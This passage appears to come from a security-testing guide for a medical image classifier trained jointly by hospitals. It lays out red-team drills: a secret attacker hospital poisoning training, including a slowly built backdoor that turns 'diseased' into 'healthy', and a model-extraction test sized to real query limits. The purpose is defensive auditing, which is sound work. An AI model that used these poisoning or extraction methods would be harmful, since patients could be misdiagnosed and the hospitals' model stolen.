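The hospitals train a copy of the classifier while one of them, working with an auditor, secretly plays the attacker. It sends one enormous update, then trains on mislabelled scans, and finally builds a backdoor slowly, keeping each update within the size limit. The auditor records how often the backdoor's trigger changes "diseased" to "healthy", how long the other hospitals take to notice, and whether they can identify the hospital responsible and restore a clean version of the classifier.

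The drill fails if the trigger works and nobody notices. It also fails if the defence suppresses honest updates, so the auditor should include an honest hospital with unusual patients and check the model's accuracy on them. A pass covers only the attacks the auditor tried, and an attacker who tailors an update to the hospitals' rule may do better.

### Copying the model under the real query limit

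A tester gets the same access as a group of dishonest clinics would have, with the same limits and the same answers. Ten clinics cooperating for a year at 30 scans a day each could send 109,500 queries. That is about 18 times the number needed for a copy with 90 percent fidelity according to the formula from HE-OFT, if that formula holds for two classes. The tester can send the same number of queries to a test server in a few days.

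He should measure how often the copy agrees with the hospitals' classifier on ordinary patient scans, and do the same for a model trained without the service's answers. If the copy agrees on 90 percent of scans and the independent model on 88 percent, the answers helped the thief little. If the independent model agrees on only 60 percent, the thief got most of what the hospitals sell from the answers.

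The hospitals will probably fail this test, but they can use the result to set their prices and decide how often to release a new version. Passing would not guarantee future protection, because a better extraction method may need fewer queries.
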